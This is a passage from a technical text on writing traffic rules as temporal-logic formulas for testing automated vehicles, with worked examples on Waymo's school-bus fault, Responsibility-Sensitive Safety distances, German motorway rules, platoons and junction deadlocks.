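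The cars behaved as if the duty to stay stopped were $h\,W\,(\neg s \vee m)$, where $m$ means "the ego vehicle seems to be blocking a priority vehicle". Waiting for a school bus and staying clear of priority vehicles are each sensible goals, but the exception $m$ gave the second precedence over the first. The correction removed that exception.

Waymo installed the correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It reported 12 citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. According to KSL's *Probe reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times*, the district said five of these happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

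Such counts depend on the definition of passing. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, covers cars that pass a bus while it is preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so, or finishing, or at any time while the stop arm is out. A bus that has just begun to extend its arm falls under this definition but may not yet satisfy $s$. A tester who used $s$ as written would count fewer incidents than NHTSA.

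An incident on 12 January 2026, after the correction, exposed a different weakness. NTSB reports that a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

The formula gives the right verdict on that drive only if $s$ comes from a reliable source, such as the cameras on the bus. If the monitor takes $s$ from the driving system's own conclusion, it treats the signals as having ended when the assistant says "No", and the car passes the test. In simulation, $s$ is easy to get right because the simulator's state includes whether the lights are on.

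In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a count of violations, because someone has to notice a violation and issue a citation for it. The 5 mph event in Waymo's own report, for example, did not lead to a citation.

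### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The school-bus rule covers one situation. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to define careful driving in general with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty of care into conditions on distance, speed and acceleration. If every vehicle meets these conditions, no collisions should occur. If one does occur, the conditions can be used to identify which vehicle broke them.

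For two cars in the same lane, RSS defines a safe distance from a worst case. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can during its response time $\rho$, and only then begins to brake, fairly gently. The distance is safe if the cars still don't touch:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right)$$

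$v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration, $b_{\min}$ is the minimum braking the rear car must apply, and $b_{\max}$ is the front car's maximum braking. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a_{\text{acc}} = 5.5$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 10$ m/s².

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). During the response time, the rear car covers 10 m at its original speed and 0.7 m more because it accelerates. It is then moving at 22.75 m/s and needs 64.7 m to stop. The front car stops in 20 m. The safe distance is therefore 10 + 0.7 + 64.7 − 20, or about 55 m.

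Most of that distance comes from assuming that the front car brakes much harder than the rear car. If both braked at 10 m/s², about 17 m would be enough. If the response time were 2 seconds and everything else stayed the same, the safe distance would be 151 m.

Being too close is not itself a violation of RSS, since another driver may have caused it. What matters is how the cars respond. Let $S$ mean that the gap is greater than $d_{\min}$, let $a_r$ and $a_f$ be the accelerations of the rear and front cars, and let $X$ mean "at the next sample". With the values above, the formula of Hekmatnejad and colleagues for distance along the lane becomes:

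$$G\bigl((S \wedge X\,\neg S) \rightarrow X(P_1 \wedge P_2)\bigr)$$

$$P_1 = (a_r \leq 5.5 \,\wedge\, a_f \geq -10)\;W_{[0,\,0.5)}\;S$$

$$P_2 = (a_r \leq -4 \,\wedge\, a_f \geq -10)\;W_{[0.5,\,\infty)}\;S$$

The rule takes effect when a safe distance becomes unsafe. For the next half second, the rear car must not accelerate at more than 5.5 m/s². After that, it must brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than 10 m/s² during this time.

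Hekmatnejad and colleagues call this an assume-guarantee requirement, in which the "if" half is the assumption and the "then" half is the guarantee. It handles the collision at the red light, because the stationary front car meets its only obligation and the rear car doesn't meet its own. But the guarantee contains obligations for both cars, so a result of "false" doesn't show which car was at fault. To judge only the rear car, a tester could replace $P_2$ with $(a_r \leq -4)\;W_{[0.5,\infty)}\;(S \vee a_f < -10)$, which releases the rear car from its obligation if the front car breaks its own. $P_1$ would need the same change.

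Cars in neighbouring lanes are often close together lengthwise without danger. RSS therefore also defines a safe sideways distance, and treats a situation as dangerous only when both the lengthwise and sideways distances are unsafe. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car drifts towards another that is already level with it, both must limit their sideways movement. If the cars already overlap sideways and one closes in from behind, the braking rule applies.

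### Human drivers under RSS

Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked these formulas on 29 recorded highway scenes from CommonRoad, a collection of driving scenarios. In one scene, a car changes lanes in front of another at second 4.5. The distance becomes unsafe after second 5.4 but is safe again by second 5.7, so the rear car has complied with the rule. The distance becomes unsafe again at second 5.9, and this time the rear driver never brakes at 4 m/s². The robustness is −7, which the monitor traces to the rear car's failure to brake at second 6.4, when the half second runs out. Since the limit is −4 m/s², a robustness of −7 means the driver was accelerating at about 3 m/s².

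Across all the scenes, the monitor found 703 violations, or 5.7% of the cases it checked. The count rises to 722 if a car must restore the distance that became unsafe last, rather than either distance. Pairs of cars that were already too close when the recording began never trigger the formula, because it requires a change from safe to unsafe. Hekmatnejad and colleagues added a clause to cover these pairs, which roughly doubled the violations, to between 11% and 12% of cases.

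The most common fault under the braking rule, by far, was a rear car braking too little, with 184 cases. In nine cases a front car caused the violation by braking too hard, which shows that the question of who was at fault does arise in real traffic.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues conclude that violations are not frequent, but the cases they count as satisfied include those in which the distance never became unsafe. Their percentages also refer to pairs of cars rather than individual cars. The 29 scenes had an average of 48 cars, with 8.8 relevant neighbours per car, which gives about 12,250 pairs but only about 1,400 cars. The share of drivers with at least one violation could therefore be much higher than 6%.

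The result also depends heavily on the parameters. The table gives the number of violations in one busy scene.

| Assumed accelerations and braking | Response time 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (front car brakes at up to 5 m/s², rear car at 6 or more) | 20 | 33 | 435 |
| Standard (10 and 4) | 90 | 204 | 606 |
| Strict (15 and 2) | 261 | 583 | 902 |

The same traffic produces anywhere from 20 to 902 violations, depending on the values used. The logic provides no basis for choosing between sets of values, and the recordings contained no information about road conditions or vehicle types that could have decided the choice. Hekmatnejad and colleagues see a role for regulators in setting the values.

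Arechiga (2019), in *Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic*, takes a similar approach with a set of contracts for driving software. If all traffic participants follow the contracts, there are no collisions, but a car that follows its contract could still collide with one that doesn't. Arechiga also offers preliminary evidence that the contracts are no more restrictive than existing guidelines for human drivers. The contracts are still useful for testing because they specify how the driving software must behave towards other traffic, and a monitor can check this on any drive.

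### A German motorway rule, from law to formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues start from the law, whereas RSS starts from a model of careful driving. They collect the relevant passages from the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, and restate each rule in precise everyday language that lawyers can check. Then they define the predicates and write the formula for each rule.

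The rule on following distance shows how much this process adds. Traffic law is usually vague, partly because courts have to decide cases with little evidence. The restated rule says that the ego vehicle must keep far enough from the vehicles ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if they stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the distance unsafe, the ego vehicle must restore it within a set time after the cut-in starts. For each other vehicle, the formula is:

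$$G\Bigl(\bigl(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{ahead} \wedge \neg O_{[0,3]}(\text{cut-in} \wedge P\,\neg\text{cut-in})\bigr) \rightarrow \text{safe distance}\Bigr)$$

$O_{[0,3]}$ means "at some time in the last 3 seconds", and $P$ means "at the previous sample". The cut-in predicate stays true for as long as the other car straddles the lane line and heads for the ego lane, so "cut-in now, but not at the previous sample" is true only when the cut-in starts.

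The exception needs a past operator because the joint state doesn't show when the other car arrived. The earlier drive with car B shows why $P$ matters too. Suppose B is 1.8 m wide and the lanes are 3.5 m wide. B then straddles the line at seconds 2 and 3, so the cut-in starts at second 2 and the exception lasts until second 5. At second 6, the gap is 6 m. Maierhofer and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking of 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the car ahead. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s at that moment, the safe distance is

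$$\frac{20^2}{2 \cdot 10} - \frac{20^2}{2 \cdot 10.5} + 0.3 \cdot 20 \approx 7.0 \text{ m}$$

and the ego vehicle violates the rule by about 1 m. Without $P$, the 3 seconds would count from the last moment of the cut-in, at second 3. The exception would then still cover second 6, and if the speeds stayed about the same, the drive would pass, because the gap is 8 m at second 7. The slower a car cuts in, the longer such a rule would excuse the ego vehicle.

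For the same speeds, the RSS parameters of Hekmatnejad and colleagues give 55 m. Both works derive a safe distance from the braking of two cars, but their results differ by a factor of eight, mainly because one assumes that the rear car may brake at only 4 m/s² and the other assumes 10 m/s².

The formula is also more lenient than the sentence it comes from. A driver who "must restore" the distance ought to be increasing it, but the formula requires nothing during the 3 seconds. The ego vehicle could even speed up towards B, as long as the distance is safe when the exception ends. Maierhofer and colleagues chose the 3-second value themselves rather than taking it from the regulation.

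They use metric temporal logic, not STL. The monitor receives only a true-or-false value for each predicate, so a search has no margin showing how close a vehicle came to breaking a rule.

Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, almost all from drone recordings of German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 94.9% |
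| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not obstruct traffic by driving slowly | 99.8% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.2% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not turn around or reverse | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of these | 36.6% |

The perfect score for the emergency lane is not evidence of how drivers behave in congestion, because none of the recordings included a situation that required one. By contrast, 37% of vehicles broke the distance rule, even though it assumes a reaction time of only 0.3 s. The required distance increases quickly when the car ahead is slower. A driver travelling at 30 m/s must stay 24 m behind a car travelling at 25 m/s, but only 11 m behind one travelling at 30 m/s.

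The 37% is a share of vehicles and the 6% for RSS is a share of pairs of vehicles, so human drivers are not necessarily six times as likely to break the motorway rule as RSS. The rules also forbid different things, since a driver breaks the motorway rule by being at an unsafe distance for even a moment, but breaks RSS only by responding poorly to that distance.

### Searching for broken laws

Once a traffic law is written as a formula, a tester can search for drives that violate it. In 2022, Yang Sun, Christopher Poskitt and colleagues presented LawBreaker, an early tool for this search. Testers write traffic laws from the driver's point of view in a language based on STL. A car can break a rule with several conditions and exceptions in several ways, so the tool is designed to find as many of these as possible instead of repeating the same violation. In simulations of Apollo, Baidu's driving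 software, it found 14 violations of Chinese traffic law, and 173 of its test cases caused accidents.

Newer work such as *STADA* also formalises the conditions of rules, and the school-bus fault shows why this matters. Tests with a simulated bus with its lights on might have missed the fault, because Waymo's cars moved off only when the software inferred that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. To find the fault in advance, a tester would have needed drives that also triggered this inference.

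## Formulas about several vehicles: pairs, roles and quantifiers

Most traffic rules involve the ego vehicle and very few others. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) counted how many other vehicles each motorway rule depends on in earlier formalisations. Keeping to the right-most lane depends on none, keeping a safe distance on one, and changing lanes safely on two. Platoons, merging queues and blocked junctions involve more, and a tester often can't say in advance which vehicles will be involved.

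### Predicates that relate two vehicles

An atomic predicate can use any quantities in the joint state, so it can compare the positions of two vehicles as easily as it can check the speed of one. Wang, Xu and Ji (2024), in *Traffic Scenario Logic*, describe a vehicle $c$ by the stretch of road it occupies, from its rear $s_c^-$ to its front $s_c^+$. Any two vehicles on the same road then stand in exactly one of three relations:

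- $c_1$ is ahead of $c_2$ if $s_{c_1}^- > s_{c_2}^+$.
- $c_1$ is behind $c_2$ if $s_{c_1}^+ < s_{c_2}^-$.
- $c_1$ covers $c_2$ if the two stretches overlap.

The robustness of "$c_1$ is ahead of $c_2$" is $s_{c_1}^- - s_{c_2}^+$, the gap between them. "Ahead" is transitive, so if B is ahead of C and C is ahead of D, then B is ahead of D. "Covers" is not transitive, because a long lorry can be level with two cars that are one behind the other.

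Plain STL handles such predicates well when the vehicles have fixed names. For example, "C stays at least 10 m behind B for 8 seconds" is $G_{[0,8]}(s_B^- - s_C^+ \geq 10)$. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) states that STL cannot specify spatial interactions between agents, but this is too strong, since the formula about B and C specifies one. Bonin, Giacomarra and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic*, more accurately describe STL as well suited to a single agent or "a small, fixed pool".

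In a simulation, the tester can fix the pool of vehicles by assigning roles before the drive. A role is a named part in a scenario. For example, the tester might make B the car that cuts in. Recorded traffic has no assigned roles, and simulated drivers who react to each other may not keep to theirs. A formula about B, C and D also places no requirement on another car that first appears at second 10.

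### Some car, or that same car

Suppose a tester wants drives in which a car merges into the ego lane and brakes within 2 seconds, and any car will do. "Merges" and "brakes" have the same thresholds as before, an offset of 0.5 m from the ego lane centre and an acceleration of −3.5 m/s². The symbol $\exists i$ means "there exists a vehicle $i$ such that". The tester could write either of these:

$$\text{Same car:}\quad F_{[0,4]}\,\exists i\,\bigl(\text{merge}_i \wedge F_{[0,2]}\,\text{brake}_i\bigr)$$

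$$\text{Any car:}\quad F_{[0,4]}\bigl((\exists i\;\text{merge}_i) \wedge F_{[0,2]}\,(\exists j\;\text{brake}_j)\bigr)$$

The next trace has four cars: the ego vehicle and B, C and D. The quantifiers range over B, C and D.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: offset (m) | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
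| C: offset (m) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C: acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| D: offset (m) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B merges at second 3 and C brakes at second 4, so the any-car formula is true. The same-car formula is false because B never brakes and C stays in the next lane. The drive is easy for the ego vehicle, but a tester who used the any-car formula would record it as a merge followed by emergency braking.

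With three cars, the any-car formula accepts nine combinations of merging car and braking car, while the same-car formula accepts only the three in which one car does both. Adjusting the time intervals cannot remove this difference, which depends on whether the variable $i$ still refers to the same car inside the second "eventually". The recorded signals can introduce the same mistake. If a trace contains only "some car is braking", or the gap to whichever car is nearest, the monitor receives no information about which car did what.

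The robustness of the any-car formula is 0.2, from B's offset at second 3. The robustness of the same-car formula is −3, from C, which brakes hard enough but is 3 m too far out to count as merging. B merges but misses the braking threshold by 3.5 m/s². A search would therefore try to move C into the lane instead of making B brake, only because 3 is less than 3.5.

The order of quantifiers and temporal operators can also matter. For a fixed set of vehicles, "eventually some car brakes" and "some car eventually brakes" mean the same thing. But "every car eventually reaches its destination", which *Rules of the Road* (2020) uses to define progress, can be true even if the cars are never all at their destinations at the same time. Likewise, "there is always a car within 10 m" can be true in steady traffic even if no single car stays that close for long.

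### What the quantifiers compute

Let $V(t)$ be the set of vehicles present at time $t$. "For all $i$" is true if the formula after it is true for every vehicle in $V(t)$, and "there exists $i$" if it is true for at least one. They are therefore a long "and" and a long "or", and their robustness $\rho$ follows from the usual rules:

$$\rho(\forall i\,\varphi_i,\,t) = \min_{i \in V(t)} \rho(\varphi_i,\,t) \qquad\qquad \rho(\exists i\,\varphi_i,\,t) = \max_{i \in V(t)} \rho(\varphi_i,\,t)$$

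For a fixed set of vehicles, a program can expand a quantifier into plain STL. The expanded formula gets longer as it relates more vehicles to each other.

| Different vehicles related | Terms for $n$ vehicles | $n = 10$ | $n = 20$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $n$ | 10 | 20 | Every vehicle keeps to the speed limit. |
| Two | $n(n-1)$ | 90 | 380 | No vehicle follows another too closely. |
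| Three | $n(n-1)(n-2)$ | 720 | 6,840 | Between $i$ and the vehicle $j$ it follows, there is no third vehicle $k$. |

These counts are for ordered pairs and triples, which apply when the vehicles have different roles, such as leader and follower. Two colliding vehicles have no such roles, so ten vehicles need only 45 collision checks. Rules about the ego vehicle also have fewer terms, because the ego vehicle always fills one of the roles. With nine other vehicles, a rule about the ego vehicle and two others has 72 terms.

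Doubling the number of vehicles makes a formula about pairs about four times as long and one about triples about nine times as long. The growth is exponential in the number of vehicles that one formula relates to each other, which is two or three for most driving rules. Bonin and colleagues write that interactions between agents make STL formulas grow exponentially, which overstates the problem for the rules in the table.

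A program can also evaluate a quantifier without expanding it. Esterle and colleagues call traffic dense if at least a given number of vehicles are within a given radius. Expanding "at least three of nine vehicles are within 50 m" produces 84 groups of three. Sorting the nine distances and subtracting the third smallest from 50 m gives the same robustness.

The minimum again causes masking, since the score of a "for all" over 45 pairs depends only on the worst pair. It also makes scores hard to compare between drives. Adding a vehicle can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the same driving tends to score worse on a busy road than on a quiet one.

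### Vehicles that enter and leave

On a real road, $V(t)$ changes all the time. The clearance rule in *ScenicRules* allows for this by using the set of vehicles that are ahead of the ego vehicle at each instant:

$$G_{[T_1,T_2]}\;\forall i \in A_{\text{front}}(t)\;\bigl(\text{distance}_i > D\bigr)$$

Because "for all" comes after "always", the rule covers a car from the moment it appears. If "for all" came first, the rule would apply only to cars that were present at the start.

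When no vehicle is ahead, the set is empty, so "for all" is true with a robustness of plus infinity, and "there exists" is false with a robustness of minus infinity. A drive on an empty road therefore gets the best possible clearance score. This is vacuous satisfaction again, so a tester should report separately whether any vehicle was ever in the set.

A car can also disappear while a formula still refers to it. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) defines Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), a language for checking what a vehicle's perception system detects. In STPL, a quantifier ranges over the objects in the current video frame, and any predicate about an absent object is false. So "the gap is at least 10 m" and "the gap is less than 10 m" are both false for a car that has left. The rules "always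 at least 10 m" and "never less than 10 m" mean the same for a car that stays, but when the car leaves, the first fails and the second still holds.

Deadlines have the same weakness. If B merges and leaves the sensors' range a second later, the same-car formula counts it as not having braked. To avoid blaming or crediting a car for what it did out of range, a tester has to add "if it is still present" to the rule or report such cases as undecided.

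### Swapped identities

Evaluating the same-car formula requires knowing which car is which. Car identities are certain in a simulator, but in a recording they depend on tracking software, which links the detections in one frame to those in the next. If the tracker swaps B and C between seconds 3 and 4, the track labelled B merges at second 3 and brakes at second 4, so the same-car formula becomes true. The any-car formula gives the same verdict with or without the swap, because it doesn't require the same car to merge and brake.

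Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that every object keeps a unique identity number, but their own example breaks this assumption. The example uses six frames, 0.04 seconds apart, from KITTI, a public collection of driving data. One formula requires some object to move to the right between two frames. As an instance, they give pedestrian number 3, whose left edge moves from pixel 522 to pixel 877, which is too fast for someone walking. In the earlier frame, pedestrian number 4 was at pixel 861, and in the later frame the number 4 is gone, so the number 3 was almost certainly reassigned to a different person. The verdict is still correct, because a cyclist did move to the right, from pixel 479 to pixel 493.

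In another of their tests, the mix-up does make the verdict less informative. The test checks the rule that an object which leaves the image on the right may reappear only on the right during the next second. Because the numbers jump between people, the rule's condition never arises, so the data satisfy the rule without testing it.

As a fallback, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest treating detections in two frames as the same object if they have the same class and their bounding boxes overlap. This works only if the frames are close enough together, and in dense traffic one vehicle's box can overlap another's.

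Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, also match objects by position, but between the real world and the detector's output. Their rule for a parking system requires that for every real pedestrian $y$ within a given range, there is a detected pedestrian $z$ in almost the same place:

$$\forall y\,\bigl(\text{pedestrian}(y) \wedge \text{near}(y) \;\rightarrow\; \exists z\,(\text{detected pedestrian}(z) \wedge |z - y| \leq \epsilon)\bigr)$$

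The formula needs no identity numbers, but it allows one detection to stand for two people. If two pedestrians walk side by side and the detector reports a single person between them, within $\epsilon$ of both, the formula is satisfied.

### Storing a time or a value

Some rules compare the present with a particular earlier moment. Suppose that after merging, B must brake and then leave the lane within 5 seconds of the merge. The STL formula $\text{merge} \wedge F_{[0,5]}(\text{brake} \wedge F_{[0,5]}\,\text{leave})$ allows B up to 10 seconds to leave, because the inner interval starts when B brakes. With one sample per second, a tester could instead list the cases, such as B braking after 1 second and leaving within 4 more, or braking after 2 and leaving within 3 more.

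Timed propositional temporal logic, which Alur and Henzinger introduced in 1994, makes the list unnecessary. Its freeze operator, written "$x.$", stores the current time in a variable $x$, and later parts of the formula can compare the time $\tau$ with it:

$$\text{merge} \wedge x.\,F\bigl(\text{brake} \wedge F(\text{leave} \wedge \tau - x \leq 5)\bigr)$$

STL* freezes signal values instead. *On Expressing and Monitoring Oscillatory Dynamics* (2012) introduced it to describe oscillations, where each peak has to be compared with an earlier one. In a driving rule, it can express a relative improvement, such as "within 4 seconds of B's arrival, the gap grows by at least 2 m":

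$$G_{[0,4]}\bigl(\uparrow\!(d \leq 0.5) \rightarrow *\,F_{[0,4]}\,(g \geq g^* + 2)\bigr)$$

The star stores the values when B arrives, and $g^*$ is the stored gap. In the original cut-in drive, the gap was 9 m when B arrived at second 4 and 11 m at second 8, so the drive satisfies this rule with zero margin. The fixed threshold of 10 m requires the gap to grow by only 0.5 m if the ego vehicle already had 9.5 m, but by 7 m if it had 3 m. *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators (STL*)* (2024) allows a formula to freeze the same signal several times, so the formula can compare three or more moments.

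*Signal first-order logic* has no freeze operator. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) explains that the logic's quantifiers range directly over times and values, so a formula can require that $g(s) \geq g(4) + 2$ at some time $s$ between 4 and 8.

With freezing, a monitor needs more memory because it must store a number, such as the gap on arrival, for every pending merge.

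### Monitoring detected objects

STPL combines freezing with quantifiers, so a formula that selects an object can also store the frame and compare the object's earlier class, position or size with its later ones. One requirement written in STPL is that the perception system gives a new object a class within 1 second and keeps that class until the object disappears. Hekmatnejad and colleagues connect this requirement to the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, when sensors detected the pedestrian but the software did not settle on a single class and so could not predict the pedestrian's path. The six KITTI frames violate the requirement because a cyclist is relabelled as a pedestrian in the third.

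STPL contains timed propositional temporal logic, for which monitoring is PSPACE-hard in general. For formulas that never use a stored variable inside the scope of another freeze, the time grows roughly with

$$(\text{objects per frame})^{\text{nested object variables}} \times (\text{number of frames})^2 \times (\text{length of the formula}),$$

with further factors for stored times and for geometric operations on regions. Five objects and three nested variables already give $5^3 = 125$ combinations. Hekmatnejad and colleagues measured the effect on a laptop, with 25 frames and a formula with three nested variables.

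| Objects per frame | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (s) | 0.06 | 0.44 | 2.4 | 20.0 |

In theory, each doubling of the number of objects multiplies the running time by 8. The measured factors are 7.4, 5.5 and 8.3. On 200 frames of real traffic with up to 24 objects, the same three-variable formula took 47 seconds, while a formula with one variable and no geometric operations took 0.008 seconds. Both are fast enough to check recordings afterwards, but the three-variable formula is too slow to check camera frames as they arrive.

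The same formula also helps find mistakes in data. It requires that if an object disappears anywhere but at the edge of the image, it was hidden behind another object. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used it to check KITTI's "largely occluded" labels and found inconsistencies in 17 of 21 sequences. But STPL returns only true or false, so it gives no robustness value to guide a search.

### A platoon after a disturbance

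Number the vehicles of a platoon from 1, the leader, to $n$. Let $g_i$ be the gap between vehicles $i$ and $i+1$, and let $e_i$ be the difference between $g_i$ and its target. After the leader starts to brake hard, no gap may fall below 2 m for 30 seconds, and within 20 seconds all the gaps must come within 1 m of their targets and stay there for 10 seconds:

$$G\Bigl(\uparrow\!\text{brake}_1 \rightarrow G_{[0,30]}\,\forall i\,(g_i \geq 2)\;\wedge\;F_{[0,20]}\,G_{[0,10]}\,\forall i\,(|e_i| \leq 1)\Bigr)$$

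If a rule requires the gap between two cars to keep returning to a target, that target has to depend on speed. In *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026), the front car brakes from 20 m/s to a standstill, and the following car aims for a gap of one second or 6 m, whichever is longer. The following car stops 6 m behind, as intended, but this violates a rule that the gap must keep returning to 10 m.

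The platoon formula needs both halves. *Rigid Communication Topologies* (2024) describes platoons whose control system is stable even though at least one pair of neighbours comes closer than the safe distance. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) tests whether a ten-vehicle platoon collides in a sudden stop, meaning that the smallest of the nine gaps reaches zero. This is single-region reachability, and a platoon whose gaps oscillate indefinitely without contact would pass the test.

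The platoon formula needs temporal operators because the gaps must recover after the disturbance. As long as no vehicle joins or leaves, quantifiers only abbreviate the conditions on the nine gaps. If an outside vehicle cuts in between vehicles 4 and 5, the formula has to specify how to identify which vehicle is directly ahead of which. *Provably-Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (2023) requires each vehicle to be at a safe distance from every platoon member ahead of it, not just the nearest, or else to brake as hard as it can. A platoon of ten vehicles has 45 such pairs.

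Engineers also want disturbances to shrink as they travel down the platoon. *Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies* (2018) defines platoon stability as this ability to damp oscillations. For a single drive, freezing can express it:

$$\forall i\;G\,*\,O\bigl(|e_i| \geq |e_{i+1}^*|\bigr)$$

At every moment, the formula stores each gap's current error and requires that the gap ahead has had an error at least as large at some time so far. Plain STL can't express this directly because the two errors occur at different times. One drive can't establish the property in general. *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017) requires bounds that do not depend on the platoon's length, so that vehicles can join or leave without affecting stability.

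### Alternate merging

German law has a rule for lanes that end. Drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in just before the road narrows, one after each vehicle that continues. Let $E$ mean that a vehicle from the ending lane passes the narrowing now, and $T$ that a vehicle from the through lane does. Let $w_E$ and $w_T$ mean that a vehicle is waiting in the ending lane or the through lane. Alternation is then:

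$$G\bigl(T \rightarrow X(\neg(T \wedge w_E)\;W\;E)\bigr)\;\wedge\;G\bigl(E \rightarrow X(\neg(E \wedge w_T)\;W\;T)\bigr)$$

After a through vehicle (T) has passed, no other through vehicle may pass while a vehicle is waiting in the ending lane, until a vehicle from that lane (E) has merged. The second half of the rule is the same with the lanes swapped. In the order T, E, T, T, E, the fourth vehicle breaks the rule if a vehicle was waiting in the ending lane at that moment. Otherwise, the order is allowed.

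This rule needs both order and quantifiers. $E$ abbreviates "there exists a vehicle that is passing now and was in the ending lane before":

$$E = \exists i\,(\text{passing}_i \wedge O\,\text{in ending lane}_i)$$

Although the alternation does not depend on who the drivers are, all the vehicles are in one lane at the narrowing, so the monitor has to store which lane each one came from. If the tracker swaps two vehicles, the monitor can report a correct merge as a violation.

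As with RSS, a verdict on the group doesn't show which driver was at fault. Determining that requires assigning parts of the formula to roles. The law is also unclear on this. Esterle and colleagues point out that it gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way and does not list alternate merging as an exception. A driver is not allowed to force their way in if nobody lets them merge, and blame for an accident is often shared.

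### Deadlock at a four-way stop

Four cars arrive at a four-way stop together, and each gives way to the car on its right, so none of them moves. A formula for this situation has to include which car is waiting for which, because "all four are standing still" is also true of four cars at red lights.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STCLocker*, do this with a wait-for graph, which has an arrow from car $i$ to car $j$ if $i$ is waiting for $j$. Driving software doesn't report its intentions, so they infer each arrow from the cars' motion. Car $i$ must have been almost stationary (below 0.01 m/s, for example) for a minimum time, and its predicted path from before it stopped must conflict with the predicted path of $j$. A queue gives a chain of arrows, but a deadlock gives a closed loop. For four different cars:

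$$\exists i,j,k,l\;\;F\,G_{[0,10]}\bigl(\text{wait}_{ij} \wedge \text{wait}_{jk} \wedge \text{wait}_{kl} \wedge \text{wait}_{li}\bigr)$$

Specifying a deadlock requires quantifiers and a duration, but not an order of events. The 10-second requirement excludes brief hesitation. Under Cheng and colleagues' definition, once the cars have stood still for the minimum time, a closed loop at a single instant is enough, so the definition also counts blockages that soon clear. The quantifiers are outside "always" so that the formula requires the same four cars to remain stuck. If they were inside, the formula would also match a junction where traffic creeps forward and different cars block each other from one second to the next.

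The formula doesn't distinguish between cars that are each waiting for the others to go and cars that are physically stuck. *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) describes four vehicles inside a junction, each occupying the space another needs next. According to *A-DRIVE* (2022), getting out of a deadlock requires a way to break the tie or at least one vehicle that yields and backs up. If the cars are still waiting at the stop lines, one driver setting off is enough to end the standoff.

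If the size of the deadlocked group is unknown, the formula grows as Bonin and colleagues warn. Ten cars can form 1,260 loops of four, and 1,112,073 loops of any size from two to ten, which is too many to write out in a formula. The tester can instead use a standard graph algorithm to check for a loop among at most 90 arrows, and treat "the graph contains a loop" as one atomic predicate.

However, this predicate has no useful margin, because a graph either contains a loop or doesn't. Cheng and colleagues therefore guide their search with a separate score, which measures how much the cars' routes overlap and whether the cars reach the shared areas at the same time. In tests with two driving systems, their search produced about 188 deadlocks, compared with 59 for the best alternative method.

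## Logics with spatial operators

Bonin and colleagues warn of exponential growth in STL formulas about interacting road users. This growth slows computation, but they consider it a worse problem that people struggle to read such formulas and to write complete and correct ones. Quantifiers solve most of this problem for rules about two or three vehicles. Chains of vehicles are harder because the number of vehicles in a queue is not known in advance. Several logics therefore add spatial operators to the temporal ones.

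### Traffic as a changing graph

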